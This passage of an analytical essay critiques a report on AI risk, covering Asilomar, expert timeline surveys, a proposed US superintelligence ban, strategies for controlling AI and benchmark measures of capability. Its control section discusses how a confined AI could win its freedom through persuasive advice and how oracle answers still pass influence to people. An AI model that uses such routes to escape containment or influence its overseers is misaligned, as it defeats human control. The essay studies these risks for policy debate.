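Eden argues that AI is risky in essentially the same way as any powerful technology, and that asking for safeguards is therefore normal. He cites the treaties that restrict the production of weapons-grade nuclear material and the sale of the machinery to make it. He also quotes Isaac Asimov's remark that hammers have handles and screwdrivers have hilts.

The comparison with nuclear controls supports the legitimacy of the debate, since nuclear inspectors aren't dismissed as luddites. It is a much weaker guide to policy, because nuclear controls depend on scarce materials and plants that are hard to hide. Eden quotes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute which says that autonomous weapons need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials, and this is a reason to expect nuclear-style controls to fail. Training the largest AI models does require scarce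 advanced chips, which governments can restrict, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file.

The comparison with tools also conflicts with Eden's own account of the danger. A hammer's handle works as a safeguard because the hammer has no goal and so does nothing to get around it. The paperclip maker is dangerous because it has a goal that a safeguard might obstruct.

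His other precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Eden says the conference called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and that "the moratorium has been universally observed". But the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had called for the moratorium in 1974, and the conference largely replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the researchers it funded. Not everyone followed them, and in 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after using recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the university's approval.

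Asilomar still shows that scientists can pause promising work while they think about safety. But those scientists were a fairly small community, many depended on the same public funders, and they could keep the experiments inside laboratories, whereas AI companies compete for customers and release their products to the public. How well the rules worked is also hard to judge, because the dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared.

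Eden cites Katja Grace's 2015 study of the Asilomar conference, which identified one main difference between the risks discussed there and those of AI. The Asilomar risks were "overwhelmingly immediate", while human-level AI seemed at least fifteen years away, a difference that has since shrunk considerably.

### When experts expect human-level AI

Eden claims that experts largely agree about when human-level AI will arrive, and compares the apparent controversy to the "so called 'debates'" on climate change. He cites no survey, and surveys from the time don't support his claim.

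Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. A typical respondent was unsure by half a century, so the 2040 median is weak evidence of a consensus. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and two of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, where interest in the subject was unusually strong.

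A few months after Eden's report, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The two questions are nearly the same, which means many of the experts can't have had a settled view.

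Forecasts published in November 2026 still disagreed, though over a shorter span. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a more demanding milestone, so the thirteen-year gap somewhat exaggerates the dispute. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of a more comparable event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

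Eden's case for a debate did not depend on a consensus about dates, because a policy maker who hears 2027 from one informed person and 2040 from another has more reason to want a debate than one who hears the same distant date from everybody.

### The dispute in late 2026

Some critics still reject the case for existential risk outright, but by late 2025 their reasons had changed. They said that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI, and that talk of extinction distracted people from the few companies that were accumulating data and computing power. Some added that an investment bubble was inflating the fear. The evidence on self-improvement has moved against them, since the AI Futures Project based its shorter forecasts mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Their complaint about distraction resembles ITIF's but comes from the opposite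 political side. ITIF feared that alarm would drive money away from AI, while the newer critics think that alarm and investment reinforce each other. Concentrated power is a real problem, but it doesn't make extinction less likely.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They consider AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects society, because they change more slowly than the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

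In Eden's terms, they accept acceleration, don't assume superintelligence and doubt the discontinuity. Chaisson also doubted it, but on cosmic grounds that gave governments nothing to act on. Their reasons lead them to propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

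## Control, human enhancement and measurement: the report's three open questions

Eden leaves three questions open. The first is whether anyone can guarantee that people will keep control of AI. Such a guarantee would make resilience less important. The second is whether machines or enhanced humans will reach superintelligence first, and the third is whether anyone can prove that AI is becoming more intelligent.

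### Can AI be controlled?

Eden is mostly pessimistic about control. He cites Bostrom's view that people would find it difficult, if not impossible, to control agents more intelligent than themselves, and Yampolskiy's view that it would be even harder if the agents could modify themselves.

One strategy, known as Friendly AI, is to build human values into the machine. Eden objects that people don't agree on what is moral. Some want wealth shared equally and others want an oppressive global caliphate, so programmers seem to need an objective theory of morality, which nobody has. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should instead pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, doubts that this helps, because people would also disagree about what their improved selves wanted, and someone would have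 to reconcile those versions before anyone could write the program.

But control may need much less than a complete morality. People who disagree about wealth and religion can still agree that a machine should stop when its operator tells it to. Developers also do not have to write values down as formulas. They can ask people to rate a language model's answers, then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. This works tolerably for users with very different moral views, but it does not guarantee good behavior, because the raters see only a small sample of what the model might do.

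Eden's other objection is that formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification, have taught engineers that such guarantees are "largely impossible". That claim is too strong. No algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it meets its specification, but people can prove that particular programs do. In 2009 an Australian team proved this for seL4, an operating system core of nearly 9,000 lines of code.

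Trained networks are much harder to verify. An engineer can reason about ordinary code piece by piece, because a programmer gave each piece a purpose. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a network's output improves, and nobody gives any of those numbers a job. Researchers can still prove some properties of small networks, for example that no slight change to an input $x$ will alter the network's decision $f(x)$:

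$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

In a common neural network design, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero, and the network follows a different simple formula for each combination of active units. With 300 units there can be up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. In 2017 researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size by ruling out most combinations without checking each one. Large language models have millions of units.

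Another problem besides size is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove. The property above fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a condition on strings of text. Eden's point about morality is therefore still a problem for verification, though less of one for everyday training.

Another strategy, confinement, seals an AI inside special hardware or a simulated world. Eden repeats Vinge's objection that an AI thinking millions of times faster than its keepers could give them helpful advice that would also set it free. The problem is inherent in confinement, because an AI is useful only if people act on its output, and acting on it lets the AI influence them.

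Pearce offers a reason to trust confinement more. He imagines that humanity lives in a simulation and suddenly becomes superintelligent. To take over the simulators' world, people would have to understand minds and defeat safeguards they had never encountered. Pearce thinks this might well be impossible. But language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about the world outside, and companies routinely connect them to that world. His thought experiment supports much stricter isolation than the industry practises.

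Eden is more hopeful about an "oracle" that can only answer yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit, which limits how much the machine can convey, though twenty answers can still pick out one option from about a million. But a bare "yes" comes without the reasons a person would need to check it, and someone who builds a plan from a thousand such answers has let the machine design the plan. An oracle also has little commercial appeal. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, which act on their own instead of only answering questions.

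### The argument over a ban

Eden thinks outlawing research into superintelligence would backfire, because independent programmers and private laboratories would carry on in secret, with no one monitoring their experiments. Any control would also have to apply worldwide, but armies and companies would have strong reasons to break it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to impose such a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it, and would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the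 law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

Sanders argued that people don't want a machine smarter than themselves to act outside their control. Some employees of AI companies agreed. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Such endorsements deserve some weight because they go against the employers' commercial interests, but they don't show what most AI company employees think. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

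Eden's warning about secret research is weaker now than it was in 2016, because an independent programmer can't train a leading model at home, and regulators can find and inspect large data centres. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs a giant data centre today would need less than a seven-thousandth of the computation in five years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and a ban would presumably slow the trend because fewer people would be working on it. A ban might therefore hold for some years and then weaken, which could still be very valuable if people used the time well.

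His point about rivals is stronger. The bill would only commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, and states would still have to find a way to verify each other's compliance. But the same argument would count against nuclear treaties, which states also have reasons to break and which Eden cites as a sensible precedent.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, raises a different objection. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. The definition is open to this criticism because matching human performance is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding the best human minds. Supporters could answer that the traits are dangerous and that their presence makes the matter urgent. They would then have to defend banning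 products people use now, as well as preventing a future catastrophe.

### AI or IA?

Eden points out that "singularity" refers to two nearly opposite predictions. In one, artificial minds overtake humanity, which writers usually describe as a threat to human existence. In the other, people merge with technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. He complains that the press confuses the two, citing, for example, an *Ars Technica* article that set out to debunk myths about AI. The complaint is fair, because a reader who hears that Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity and Hawking feared it may think they disagreed about the same event.

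By Eden's own account, the division between bad machines and good posthumans is too simple. Elsewhere in the report, he says a superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to humanity whether it is artificial or posthuman. Enhanced people would also keep human ambitions and rivalries unless they chose to remove them.

Eden sees a race between artificial intelligence and human enhancement, and borrows Pearce's question, "Will our successors be our descendants?" Pearce argues that a full superintelligence would have to master both the formal side of the mind, such as logic, and the subjective side, such as what pain is like. He thinks a conventional digital computer can't have unified conscious experience, because consciousness depends on quantum properties of matter that a program can't reproduce. In his view, such a "digital zombie" could not even know that it lacked consciousness, and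 only living minds that edited their own biology could become fully superintelligent.

Pearce also wants people to use biotechnology to raise their baseline mood permanently. Their mood would still rise and fall with events, but within a much happier range. He presents this as a way to improve life without first settling whose values are right.

Few neuroscientists share Pearce's quantum account of consciousness. Even if it is correct, it gives little reason to think people are safe from machines. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything. A machine that couldn't know what pain is like might still be far better than people at writing software or designing weapons. Such a machine could be dangerous even though it would be an incomplete superintelligence by Pearce's definition.

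The two routes also overlap. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines needs both, and a scanned brain running as software could be called either a human mind or an artificial one. A team of AI agents arguably already amplifies the intelligence of the programmer who directs it, without any direct intervention in the brain.

Progress in changing the brain itself has been much slower than in AI. By September 2025 twelve people had received an implant from Neuralink, Musk's brain-interface company. The implants restore the ability of people with paralysis to control a computer, but they don't raise anyone's intelligence above the normal range. Genetic enhancement is also slow, because a child born in 2026 won't be an adult until the mid-2040s. Meanwhile, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were rapidly getting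 better at the skills used in AI research and development. Pearce accepted that if an intelligence explosion was imminent, society would be unlikely to adopt his programme in time. His programme probably needs a long pause in AI development, like the one Sanders and Casar propose.

### Is AI becoming more intelligent?

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that the singularity was not near. In Eden's summary, Allen objected that each new capability merely applied existing technology, and that the systems remained narrow, rigid and brittle. Eden leaves the dispute open, but thinks a good measure of machine intelligence might help settle it.

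Part of the trouble is that the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. Textbooks defined the field by problems that seemed difficult but solvable, such as playing the quiz game *Jeopardy!* or chess. Once machines could do these things, the tasks no longer seemed to require much intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, translate text or recommend films. On this view, the question "Is AI becoming more intelligent?" isn't about any single thing, but one can still compare a particular system with an earlier one.

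The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that applies to any agent, whether human, animal or machine:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could generate, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

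Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024.

| Agent | Score in the simple environment | Score in the complex environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 0.113 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 0.013 |

The first agent comes out more than eight times as intelligent, although the scores are mirror images.

Eden misreads the measure. He says it defines an agent's intelligence "as a function of the environment in which it operates", so that the same agent can be highly intelligent in one environment and not in another. That describes $V$, the score in a single environment. Legg and Hutter's $\Upsilon$ adds up the scores from all environments, so each agent has one number regardless of where it is. Eden also treats Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of difficulty, but a short program can define a very hard problem,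 just as the brief rules of chess define a hard game.

He is right that the measure is impractical, because no algorithm can compute $K$ for every environment. The value of $K$ also depends on the programming language, and in a language that swapped the two environments' complexities, the second agent would score higher.

### What researchers can measure

Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, put AI models and tests on a common scale. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests:

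$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as enough other models link their tests. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b=1$, that would raise a score of 50% to 63%.

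METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a similar curve in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* but measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

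The combined scale answers much of Allen's objection. A single capability number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, which would be surprising if each system could do only one thing. The companies may have trained for many skills at once rather than found one general ability, but the resulting systems still aren't narrow.

AI agents can also be brittle, succeeding at some tasks and failing at others of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of agents' work on its own research, found similar unevenness. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, as Udinmwen reported,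 but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

METR's tasks also come with clearer instructions than most jobs, and the human times are those of a competent newcomer, not someone who knows the project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its combined index. Judgment is also a weak point. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

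Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these gaps undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Naam combined the index with METR's chart to get a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the leading models of September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes. The ratio was 33 when Naam matched the models more closely. Some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible as set. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% reliability at any task length. But it is hard to explain the whole gap this way, and a company that wants to replace a worker needs reliability.

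It is harder still to tell whether progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase.

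But "twice as fast" depends on the scale. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much. Stretching the upper part of a scale keeps every model in the same order and makes recent progress look faster. Ho and colleagues get their units by assuming a particular curve. When they looked for accelerations in simulated data that had none, they got false alarms 38% of the time on average.

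None of these scales measures whether a system follows instructions or what it does when nobody is watching, which is what matters for control. Outsiders can't check all the evidence on speed either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Eden had linked the control of AI to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead people with private information to act in the common interest. He had in mind actors who use what they know for their own ends, and AI companies now have a commercial reason to withhold the best evidence of acceleration.
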